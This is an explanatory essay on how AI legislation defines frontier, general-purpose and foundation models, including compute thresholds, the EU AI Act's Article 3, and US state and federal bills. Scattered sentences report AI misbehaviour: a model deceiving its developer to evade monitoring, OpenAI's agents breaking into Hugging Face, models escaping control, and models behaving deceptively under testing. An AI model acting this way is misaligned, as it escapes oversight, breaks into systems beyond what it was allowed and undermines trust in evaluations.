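# Defining frontier AI, general-purpose AI, public safety and open source in AI legislation

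## What a definition does in an AI law

Laws on artificial intelligence usually open with a list of defined terms, and the rest of the law applies only to what those terms cover. Since 2023, the European Union, several US states and the US federal government have adopted or proposed rules for the most capable AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The scope of these rules depends mostly on four terms: "frontier" model, "general-purpose" model, "public safety" (or a more specific harm used in its place) and "open source".

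Frontier AI, general-purpose AI, public safety and open source have no fixed technical meanings, so the legislature has to define them. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, if the term is left vague, cautious companies obey rules that were never meant for them, others break rules without realising it, and the public suffers from weaker protection and more lawsuits.

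### Coverage, triggers and exemptions

A definition in an AI law determines whom the law covers, which events trigger a duty, and what falls outside the law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has clear examples of all three.

The term "frontier developer" determines who the law covers. It means an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that sells an app built on someone else's model and does no training of its own is not covered.

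The definition of "critical safety incident" determines what a developer must report to the Commerce Department. The developer has 72 hours to report once it has good reason to believe that such an incident has occurred. Theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, counts as an incident. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

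Definitions often contain exemptions that are easy to miss. In the FRONTIER Act, the definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation, so a developer can send a new model to outside testers without publishing the report that a commercial launch requires. The definition of "property" excludes the loss of value of equity, so if a model caused a $10 billion fall in the stock market, that loss would not count toward the $1 billion in property damage that the bill treats as catastrophic.

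A one-word edit can change which developers a requirement applies to. Section 4 of the bill requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to hire an outside auditor every year. "Large" means that over the past 36 months the developer and its affiliates had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Suppose a company has trained one model above the compute line and, over that period, had $80 million in revenue and spent $600 million on AI development. Under the current bill, it must publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical incidents, but it does not need a safety framework or an annual audit. If the word "large" were deleted from section 4, it would need both. Changing "and" to "or" in the definition of "large" would have the same effect on this company, but the edit would not appear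 in section 4.

Cross-references between definitions need as much care as the wording. The bill as filed defines a frontier developer partly by reference to "subsection (l)" of the definitions section, but the definitions there are numbered, not lettered. The drafters plainly meant paragraph 12, since l is the twelfth letter, and a court would probably read it that way. Still, the broken reference concerns the compute threshold, which every duty in the bill depends on.

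### The working vocabulary

Legislatures write statutory definitions into acts, and only another act can change them. Agencies write regulatory definitions, usually under powers that an act gives them, though occasionally one appears in an executive order. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a trade-off between the two. An agency can draw on specialist staff and revise its wording faster and far more easily than Congress can amend a law. A statute has more democratic legitimacy and survives legal challenges that might defeat a regulation. An agency can generally clarify a statutory definition but not override it. Many regimes therefore put a broad definition in the act and a more technical one in the regulations.

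Most laws in this field identify powerful models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. If a developer runs 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second, together they perform 10^19 per second. At that rate, training reaches the 10^26 threshold that US laws use in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

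The threshold is a total number of operations, which is easy to confuse with the speed at which hardware performs them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine frameworks for frontier AI. It expands FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second", which is a measure of speed. A statute that made the same mistake would regulate machines instead of models, and no existing machine would meet a threshold of 10^26 operations per second.

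A model is also different from a system. The model is the trained network, and the system is the product around it, including its interface, its safeguards and often the software that lets the model operate a computer. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, points out that OpenAI Codex, Claude Cowork and OpenClaw are agentic systems and not frontier models, and concludes that model-level rules will not cover them. That is slightly overstated, because when such a system runs on a covered model, the model's developer still has legal duties. But whoever builds the surrounding software may not have trained a model, and a law that covers only models would then not apply to them. California's SB 53 blurs the distinction by defining an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system", in the wording that Counsel Stack reproduces.

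Legislatures use compute as a proxy for the damage a model could do, because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage. It is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it afterwards. But either relationship can weaken, for instance when better methods produce a dangerous model with less compute than the law's threshold.

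When the proxy doesn't match the concern behind a law, a definition can be over-inclusive, covering things the law had no reason to regulate, or under-inclusive, missing things it was meant to regulate. Successive versions of California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, tried to prevent first under-inclusion and then over-inclusion. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* models that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test was meant to cover newer models that achieved the same performance with less computation. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, so that falling chip prices would not bring smaller firms under the law. At 2024 prices the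 cost floor excluded nobody, because any training run of that size already cost more than $100 million. It would have begun to exclude models years later, and removing it then would have required a new act.

### Where "frontier AI" came from

In ordinary use, "frontier" describes how a model compares with others. Sexton defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable at a given time, and named seven in May 2026 while noting that the list changes constantly. This relative meaning suits journalism better than law, since a model can drop off the list without becoming any safer.

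The regulatory sense of "frontier AI" goes back to July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, used the term for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The paper argued that these models present an unusual regulatory problem because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and the capabilities spread as others copy or steal the model.

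That definition made potential harm a condition of belonging to the category. It expressed the researchers' concern well, but it is awkward as a legal test because someone has to judge how dangerous a model could be before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued three months later, had a similar feature. Its main definition, of a "dual-use foundation model", depended on high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. But the order also gave companies a compute figure to use until the Commerce Department wrote something better. The newer US state laws use compute to define a frontier model and a separate term, "catastrophic risk", to define the harm. The EU's counterpart is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats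 all these terms as attempts to solve the same problem, but not as synonyms.

The transparency section of the FRONTIER Act gives "public safety" as a reason for a developer to withhold information from a published report, but the bill's list of definitions doesn't include the term.

### The main texts and where they stand

- Executive Order 14110 dates from October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.
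- The EU AI Act, which the Union enacted in June 2024, is in force and covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the US state laws, by CSIS's comparison.
- California's SB 1047 passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.
- California's SB 53 became law with Newsom's signature on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
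- New York's RAISE Act received Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in December 2025, and the state amended it in March 2026.
- Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which makes outside evaluation compulsory where California and New York leave it optional.
- The FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, has been before the House since 23 July 2026 and is not law.

The federal bill seems to have moved little since. It has six sponsors, three from each party. On 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for a committee markup that month. Subramanyam also wanted new language on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform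 Hugging Face. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by 17 September House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer and none had reached the floor. At the start of November, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still described the FRONTIER Act as a proposal.

Congress has little time left to pass this bill, which will otherwise lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The sponsors would then have to introduce it again, and every definition in it would be open to renegotiation. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but even close observers are unsure what the new majority will want (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

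The outcome matters for the state definitions too. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill would displace on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. If the federal definition were too narrow, the states might no longer be free to fill the gap.

### The duty and the harm come before the words

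How a law should define "frontier model" depends on what the law will require people to do and what it is meant to prevent, so drafters need to decide those first.

A definition can be broader when it triggers a duty to publish a report than when it lets the government block a model, because wrongly including a harmless model does less damage. An unnecessary report wastes some staff time, whereas an unnecessary block takes a harmless product off the market. A broad publication duty also helps the regulator see which models might one day justify stronger measures. There is still a limit to how broad the definition should be, because under the FRONTIER Act a reporting failure can cost up to $1 million a day, which is a serious matter for a small laboratory that the definition happens to cover.

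The FRONTIER Act broadly follows this logic. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model, but only very large developers must submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. The power to suspend a model applies to frontier developers of any size, but a separate condition limits its use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a final order requires a written finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and it expires after 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce makes a new finding. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts 45 days. A law can therefore use one definition of a model for both a light duty and a heavy power, provided the power has its own test.

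People already disagree about how strict that test should be. In October Anthropic circulated a rival draft, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. The court could do so only for a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Lau and colleagues report that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and that Anthropic replied that it would reconsider the risk thresholds.

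California's experience also suggests that a bill's duties can matter more than its definitions in deciding whether it becomes law. SB 1047 and SB 53 both set their main threshold at 10^26 operations. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it put obligations on compute providers and auditors. SB 53, which became law, mostly requires developers to publish and report. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where modest bills close to existing industry practice have become law and the most demanding ones have not. The comparison is imperfect because Newsom's veto message also faulted SB 1047 for focusing only on the largest and most expensive models, which is an objection to its definition.

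The threshold in a definition can depend on the harm the law targets. Executive Order 14110 set its interim threshold at 10^26 operations for general models but at 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, where a much smaller model might help someone make a pathogen. For other harms, a "frontier" definition is unsuitable. Sexton observes that scams, deepfakes and intimate images made without consent don't require a frontier model. Congress addressed the last of these with the Take It Down Act, which punishes the person who distributes the images and so doesn't need to define a frontier model.

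## Defining "general-purpose AI"

"Frontier" describes how advanced a model is, while "general-purpose" describes how many different things it can do. The EU AI Act uses generality as its basic test for whether to regulate a model, an idea its drafters came to late. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in a set of expert commentaries on AI definitions, recount that the European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, didn't fit this scheme because it had no single purpose: it could screen job applicants, write poems and explain tax law. The European Parliament wanted public disclosures about every foundation model, while the Council, which represents the member states, preferred a code of conduct. The final Act places basic duties on all general-purpose models and adds heavier ones for models with systemic risk.

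The base duties are mostly paperwork. A provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A somewhat loose definition is acceptable when the duties are this light. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer near the boundary needs to know whether the definition covers its model.

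### Article 3(63), element by element

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

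The law firm Freshfields points out that the Act doesn't define "AI model". The nearest substitute is in *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and help courts interpret them. It treats a model as a component of an AI system, not a system in itself, but doesn't specify how to distinguish one model from another. The Commission's later guidance treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as work on the same model.

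The definition also mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its training data, such as the next word in a sentence. This is an example rather than a requirement, because the phrase starts with "including where". A model that learned mostly by trial and error could still qualify.

The definition centres on "significant generality", but the article gives no measure of it. *General-purpose AI models*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts general-purpose models with specialised ones that learn a single, narrowly defined task. This contrast separates the extremes but doesn't settle the cases in between. Under *Recital 98*, models with at least a billion parameters that learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision "should be considered to display significant generality".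 This threshold is low, since models small enough to run on a phone can exceed it. Recital 99 adds that large generative models, which produce text, audio, images or video, are a typical example.

Competence is a separate requirement, because a model could attempt many tasks and do them all badly. Lenhart and colleagues criticise the Commission for not defining "competently". They also question the underlying assumption that only competent models pose risks worth regulating, since human incompetence is often the reason for regulation. The assumption is reasonable if the worry is that a capable model could help someone build a weapon. It is weaker for a law that also protects health and fundamental rights, because a model that gives poor medical advice in many languages may do more harm than a more competent one.

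The integration element excludes very little, since companies can build almost any model into some product. But it explains why the Act regulates models at all, which is that downstream companies need information only the model's developer has. Because the definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", a provider can't avoid it by offering remote access instead of a download.

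Recital 97 words the research exception more narrowly than the article does, limiting it to models used before their release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. It also exempts a developer that uses its own model for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. For example, if a bank trains a language model only for its staff, who use it to summarise their own meetings, the bank has no obligations under these rules. If the staff use it to decide loan applications, the Commission treats the model as placed on the market. Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

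The research exception is in some tension with the rules for the systemic-risk tier. The Commission expects a provider to estimate compute before the main training run starts and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The model is still in development at that point, so on a literal reading it is not yet a general-purpose AI model. The two are consistent only if the exception doesn't cover a model that its developer already intends to sell.

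### Why the Act also defines a general-purpose system

Article 3(66) defines a "general-purpose AI system" as an AI system based on a general-purpose AI model that "has the capability to serve a variety of purposes". Suppose a developer trains a language model and offers it to the public as a chat assistant, and a travel company uses the same model in a bot that handles only hotel bookings. The developer has duties for the model. Under Recital 100, a system qualifies only if the model gives it that capability, so the assistant is a general-purpose system and the bot is an ordinary AI system. Because the definition depends on capability, the travel company may have accidentally built a general-purpose system if users can easily get the bot to write their essays.

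Article 3(66) is also unclear about whether a product must allow both direct use and integration into other systems. It joins the two with "as well as", which could mean that both are required, whereas Recital 100 uses "or". If both were required, a chat assistant that other companies cannot connect to their own software would not qualify, and the drafters can hardly have intended that.

The Act needs separate definitions of models and systems because a model's developer knows what went into training, while the company building a product on it knows what the product is for. A law that covered only models would miss a hiring tool whose danger lies in how an employer uses it, while one that covered only systems would make every small company that built on a model document training data it had never seen. The Act therefore places documentation and copyright duties on the model's provider and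 applies its bans, high-risk rules and transparency duties to systems.

Responsibility can still be unclear when a general-purpose system is put to a high-risk use. Lenhart and colleagues discuss a teacher who uses a language model to evaluate students. Under the Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, but it is unclear whether that includes the teacher or the school. If the duties fell on the model's developer instead, it would have to predict every high-risk use and perhaps train a different model for each.

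Defining both general-purpose models and general-purpose systems helps with AI agents, which caused problems for laws that cover only models. The European Commission has explained in its answers to public questions that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as a system, because it usually has an interface. The rules for both models and systems therefore apply, and the Act needs no separate definition of an agent.

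### How the Commission made generality testable

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give developers an "indicative criterion" they can calculate, unlike "significant generality". A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text. The guidelines reject a list of required capabilities as unworkable because models vary so much.

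The Commission chose these outputs because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other kind of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. Image and video models usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes them because they can produce varied content. The criterion excludes some models that might be very general, such as one that controls many kinds of robot across many kinds of work but outputs only motor commands.

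The compute figure converts Recital 98's billion parameters into operations. For many language models, training takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. With a billion parameters, C reaches 10^23 at about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission prefers compute to parameter count because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number.

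Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the draft version set the threshold at 10^22 operations. The Commission raised it to 10^23 after deciding that several models in its reference sample were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research. It based the final figure on eight unnamed models, whose compute is only loosely related to their size. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5 × 10^22 operations and falls below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but processed 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10^23 operations, and is above the threshold.

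The texts conflict on the larger of those two models. It has well over a billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so Recital 98 points towards treating it as general-purpose, while the criterion points the other way. Its provider would be unwise to rely on the criterion alone. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls the criterion "not an absolute rule", and in exceptional cases a model above the threshold may not be general-purpose, or one below it may be. The guidelines don't bind providers, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

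The criterion is still useful to small developers, most of whom need to check only one number. It also allows a rough estimate of how many models the Act covers. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

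#### The guidelines' examples

The guidelines describe one model that meets the definition and nine that don't. The model that meets it was trained on a broad range of text from the internet and other sources, using 10^24 operations, and the Commission concludes that it is "likely" general-purpose. The first of the other nine used 10^22 operations and can't perform a wide range of tasks, so it meets neither the compute criterion nor the generality criterion.

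The other eight models each used 10^24 operations. Two of them, one for playing chess or video games and one for modelling weather or physical systems, don't generate the kind of output the criterion requires. The remaining six transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, repair damaged images, compose songs and make sound effects. The Commission says all six meet the criterion and excludes them only because each can do just a narrow set of tasks. So in six of the nine exclusions, the measurable test wrongly includes the model, and a judgement about its range of tasks corrects the error. The guidelines don't show how to make that judgement, because each of these examples either assumes the model is narrow or excludes it only if it is.

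The Commission also applies its criterion loosely. It treats the image sharpener as meeting the criterion because the model "can generate images", but the criterion requires generating images from text, and a sharpener starts from another image. A strict reading would have excluded the model without an exception.

The sound-effects model is the most informative of the nine examples. It can produce speech, so it meets the criterion, but its speech doesn't stay consistent over a brief conversation. The Commission excludes it if sound effects are all it can do competently, which implies that producing speech badly doesn't count as competence. This is the closest the guidelines come to explaining "competently". The examples would have been more useful if they had included a model below the threshold that still qualifies, and one or two above it whose range was in doubt.

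#### What changed in 2026

The main amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. It postpones many of the high-risk rules. It also clarifies the definition of "safety component" in Article 3 and adds definitions of small and mid-sized companies (amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, lists the obligations for general-purpose models among the unchanged parts.

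The Omnibus makes the distinction between a model and a system more important. According to Cooley, the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise an AI system built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. National authorities still lead supervision in areas such as policing and finance. The rule doesn't apply if the underlying model is not general-purpose, so a company may now care about the classification because it affects who regulates it.

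The 10^23 criterion also remains in effect. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026, and the July 2025 guidelines are still the ones that cover general-purpose models.

### The "foundation model" in US law

California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER Act use a shorter test, which defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A model must meet all three conditions, and none sets a numerical threshold.

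This vagueness does less harm than it would in Europe, because the US laws use "foundation model" only as part of the definition of "frontier model", which also requires more than 10^26 operations. Developers below that threshold don't need to determine whether their models are general. The question arises only for a very large specialised model, such as one trained with more than 10^26 operations mainly to write software. The developer of such a model would have so much money at stake that it would certainly raise the question, and it could dispute each condition in the definition of "foundation model".

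"Broad data" could refer to the range of subjects, sources, formats or languages. A scrape of the whole web is broad by any of these measures. A collection of every known protein sequence covers all of life but contains only one kind of information. Developers often train a model on general text first and then on a specialty, and such a model has learned from broad data even if most of its recent training was narrow.

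"Designed for" makes the developer's intention part of the test. The EU definition depends on what a model displays and can do, so it covers abilities that nobody planned. Under the US wording, a company could argue that it designed a model only for programming, however well the model does other things. Replacing "designed for" with "capable of" would rule out that argument, but a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins to train a frontier model, and nobody can test the model's capabilities then. The design, however, already exists on paper. A drafter could cover both situations with "designed for or capable of".

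"Wide range" sets no minimum number of tasks, and how much it covers depends heavily on the word before it. Under the EU test, a model must be capable of performing a wide range of tasks, whereas under the US test it must be adaptable to them. A language model that has had only its first round of training often continues whatever text it receives and follows instructions poorly. It might fail a strict test of competence, but it would easily count as adaptable, because a modest amount of further training would turn it into an assistant. However, with enough new data and money a company can adapt almost any neural network to almost anything, so "adaptable" needs some limit on effort, which these definitions don't provide.

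#### The five-part test in H.R. 8094

A second federal bill leans more heavily on generality. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2026 as H.R. 8094, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to require public information about training data and model operation. Its definition of a foundation model has five parts:

- The model is trained on broad data.
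- It generally uses self-supervision.
- It generally contains at least a billion parameters.
- It is designed for generality of output.
- It generally applies in many contexts, adapts to many tasks, or can produce "a wide range of outputs".

Most of the definition's wording comes from President Biden's rescinded executive order, which required "at least tens of billions of parameters" and made dangerous capability part of the definition. H.R. 8094 lowers the size threshold and moves dangerous capability into a separate test of which companies must comply. It also keeps a useful rule against evasion, under which a model still counts even if its developer has added protections meant to stop users from reaching its unsafe capabilities.

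The word "generally" makes the size requirement ambiguous. The bill calls all five parts "requirements", but a model that must *generally* contain a billion parameters might be allowed to have fewer, so it is unclear whether the definition covers the 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's sample. If the drafters meant a minimum, they should delete the word, and if they meant to describe typical models, they should say that size alone doesn't decide whether a model qualifies. The last part excludes almost nothing, because the word "or" lets a model meet it merely by producing varied outputs, and even a translation program produces a different sentence for every input.

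These flaws matter in H.R. 8094 because the bill can cover models far below 10^26 operations. It applies to a company whose foundation model passes that threshold, has over 10 million monthly users, has over 10 million monthly downloads, or performs well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to interests such as security, civil rights or public health. Whether the bill applies to the company behind a popular small model may therefore depend only on the definition of "foundation model".

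The bill also has a numbering error. It lets the Federal Trade Commission update the number of "monthly output instances" in the first of the four company tests, but that test concerns risky tasks and contains no such number. Presumably, an earlier draft included a test based on outputs, and the drafters removed it without correcting the cross-reference.

### Attempts to measure generality directly

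Researchers proposed tests of generality while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2023) would have covered any system that can accomplish, or adapt to accomplish, a range of distinct tasks, including some for which nobody intentionally and specifically trained it. The last condition separates a model with open-ended abilities from a bundle of functions that engineers added one at a time. But developers now deliberately train models on huge collections of tasks, and the more tasks they include, the fewer are left that could show generality under this definition. A model could therefore look less general as it becomes more capable.

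Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) compared four approaches in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*: quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence.

Counting tasks is the most intuitive way to measure generality, but the result depends on how tasks are divided. A program that translates between any two of 100 languages performs one task if all translation counts as a single task, or 9,900 if each ordered pair of languages counts separately (100 × 99). Without an agreed list of tasks, a lawyer could defend either figure.

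Measuring performance would give "competently" a meaning if someone set a pass mark for each task. However, the pass mark soon goes out of date, and developers can train models towards a published test. A test of adaptability measures how much extra data or training a model needs to learn a new task, which fits the US wording well. A fair test requires access to the model's weights and a standard set of unfamiliar tasks, and the result will change as methods of adapting models improve. A test of emergence checks for abilities the developer didn't plan, so it has the same weakness as the definition by Gutierrez and colleagues, and it also requires good records of what the developer planned.

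The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, brought together experts to advise on categorising models. One approach from that work borrows from human ability testing and assesses a model across broad cognitive domains, considering how even its scores are as well as how high. Suppose one model scores 70 in each of five domains, while another scores 100 in three and 25 in two. Both average 70, but only the first is strong in every domain. This approach is closer to the ordinary meaning of "generality" than a compute threshold is. However, someone must still choose the domains and the minimum score, and small developers would find the testing expensive.

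Any direct test can also give misleading results. Lenhart and colleagues note that a company may test its model too little, whether to avoid regulation or for other reasons, and that some models have behaved deceptively under testing. Compute is a cruder measure of generality, but it avoids both problems. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy. It is still looking for other criteria that small companies could apply fairly easily, and may use benchmarks in future.

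### Four models put to the test

The differences between the definitions are easiest to see with specialised models. Suppose each of the four models below has several billion parameters and used 10^24 operations in training. None would be a frontier model under the US laws, so the middle column shows only whether each would be a foundation model.

| Model | EU Act and the 10^23 criterion | Three-part US test | H.R. 8094 |
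|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | Probably outside | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| Speech transcriber | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Image generator | Probably inside | Arguable | Arguable |
| Coding model | Almost certainly inside | Probably inside | Probably inside |

The protein model learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins and proposes new ones, which it writes as strings of letters. The Commission includes text because language lets a model communicate and reason, which suggests that these strings don't count as text. The model may perform several distinct tasks within biology, such as predicting what a protein does and designing a better version, but a court would probably see that as one field. The US tests exclude the model because they require it to be "designed for generality of output". All three definitions would therefore miss a model that might help someone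 design a toxin. Generality is a poor proxy for biological danger, so a legislature worried about that danger needs a separate category, as the executive order had with its lower threshold for biological data.

The transcriber is not general-purpose under the EU guidelines if it only transcribes, because they specifically exclude such a model. Its training data may be very broad, with thousands of speakers discussing every subject, and its output is as varied as human speech. It would therefore meet H.R. 8094's "wide range of outputs" condition, and only the "designed for" condition keeps it outside that bill's definition. If the developer instead builds the transcriber from a general language model that can also summarise a recording and answer questions about it, the EU classification could change. The EU test would then depend on everything the model can do, even if the company sells it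 only for transcription.

Image generators are harder to classify, because it is unclear whether drawing a logo, illustrating a children's book and mocking up a kitchen are distinct tasks or the same task with different subjects. The Commission lists text-to-image models in its criterion, which mostly settles the question in favour of covering them. The US definitions have no such rule, and "generality of output" could mean pictures of anything or output of any kind.

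A small change in an assumption can also move a model across the compute threshold. The Commission estimates the compute of an image model in its reference sample from 200,000 hours on chips that can perform 3 × 10^14 operations per second, assuming that they ran at 50% of capacity. This gives about 1.08 × 10^23 operations, just above the threshold. At 45%, the estimate would be 9.7 × 10^22, just below it.

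The coding model meets the EU criterion because the Commission counts code as text. Its range is also wide on any sensible view, since the same skill can produce a payroll program, a physics simulation or an attack on a hospital's network. Under the US tests, its developer could argue that it designed the model for one kind of output. A court might well reject that argument, given how much code can do, but the developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have reason to make it, because the full set of frontier duties depends on the outcome. The frontier laws are meant to prevent cyberattacks, among other harms, so a drafter who wants them to cover coding models should name code in the definition, as the Commission did.

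## Choosing what makes a model "frontier"

A test of generality can't separate the most powerful models from ordinary ones, so a law on frontier AI needs a further criterion. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and lists what the review must consider. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public AI policy archive, the department should aim for definitions that are simple to apply and let developers know as early as possible, preferably before training, whether the law will apply to them. People outside the company should also be able to verify the result.

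Those are tests of convenience, and even an arbitrary criterion, such as whether a model's name begins with G, would pass them all. The criterion must also pick out the models the legislature is worried about, and the criteria that try to do this most directly tend to be the hardest to apply.

### Six possible criteria

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares most of the criteria in the table below. Designation differs from the other criteria because an official can designate a model based on any of them.

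| Criterion | What it measures | When the answer is available | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic used in training | Estimate before training, total afterwards | The developer, or an inspector with its records |
| Capability | What the model can do | Forecast before training, test results afterwards | Anyone with access to the model and good tests |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | After training, and often only after release | Experts, who may disagree |
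| Novelty | How little regulators know about such models | Before training only through a proxy | The regulator |
| Number of users | How far the model has spread | After release | The provider, from its account records |
| Designation | An official's judgement | When the official decides | A court reviewing the decision |

Training compute best meets California's practical tests. Developers have to reserve chips well in advance, so they know roughly how large a training run will be. Parameter count and dataset size are also measurable, but compute tracks performance more closely and is harder to manipulate. *Legal Considerations* therefore treats the other two mainly as backups.

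Compute is still only a proxy, and the paper cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful when people start aiming at it. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 6%, avoid every duty that starts at 10^26, and still have a model that is almost as capable.

A capability criterion classifies a model directly by what it can do. The legislature can describe the capability in general terms and leave the details to whoever applies the law, or it can specify a test and a pass mark. A specific test is better placed in a regulation than in a statute, since tests go out of date. Either way, the main difficulty is measurement. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks or questions, covers only a small part of what a general model can do, and a low score may mean that the testers used the model badly. Results also arrive late. A developer can forecast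 some scores from smaller models, but one of the original reasons for regulating frontier models was that dangerous abilities can appear without warning.

A drafter also has to decide whether the capability standard should be relative or absolute. Suppose the best model today scores 60 on a test of laboratory skills, and three years later the best scores 90 while 40 others score above 60. A relative standard, covering models that match the best, would still cover only a few, but it would drop today's best model even though that model would be no less dangerous. An absolute standard, covering every model that scores at least 60, would cover 42 models, including today's best, and would apply to a growing number of small developers.

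Defining the category by risk would directly address the legislature's concern and let the law exclude a very capable model that is demonstrably safe. But risk depends on much more than the model. A model that finds software vulnerabilities is more dangerous when hospitals run old software than after they update it, so a model could enter or leave the category without its developer doing anything. *Legal Considerations*, which postdates the SB 1047 veto, describes the science of rigorous safety evaluation as still in its infancy. A legislature can avoid some of this difficulty by naming the kinds of risk it cares about instead of requiring anyone to measure how severe they are.

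Novelty is the least familiar criterion for AI, although US law has long used it elsewhere. The Toxic Substances Control Act restricts the manufacture of any "new chemical substance", meaning one that isn't on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. A similar AI law would cover a new model only until regulators understood it well enough. A novelty criterion fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" and directs attention to dangers that nobody has thought of.

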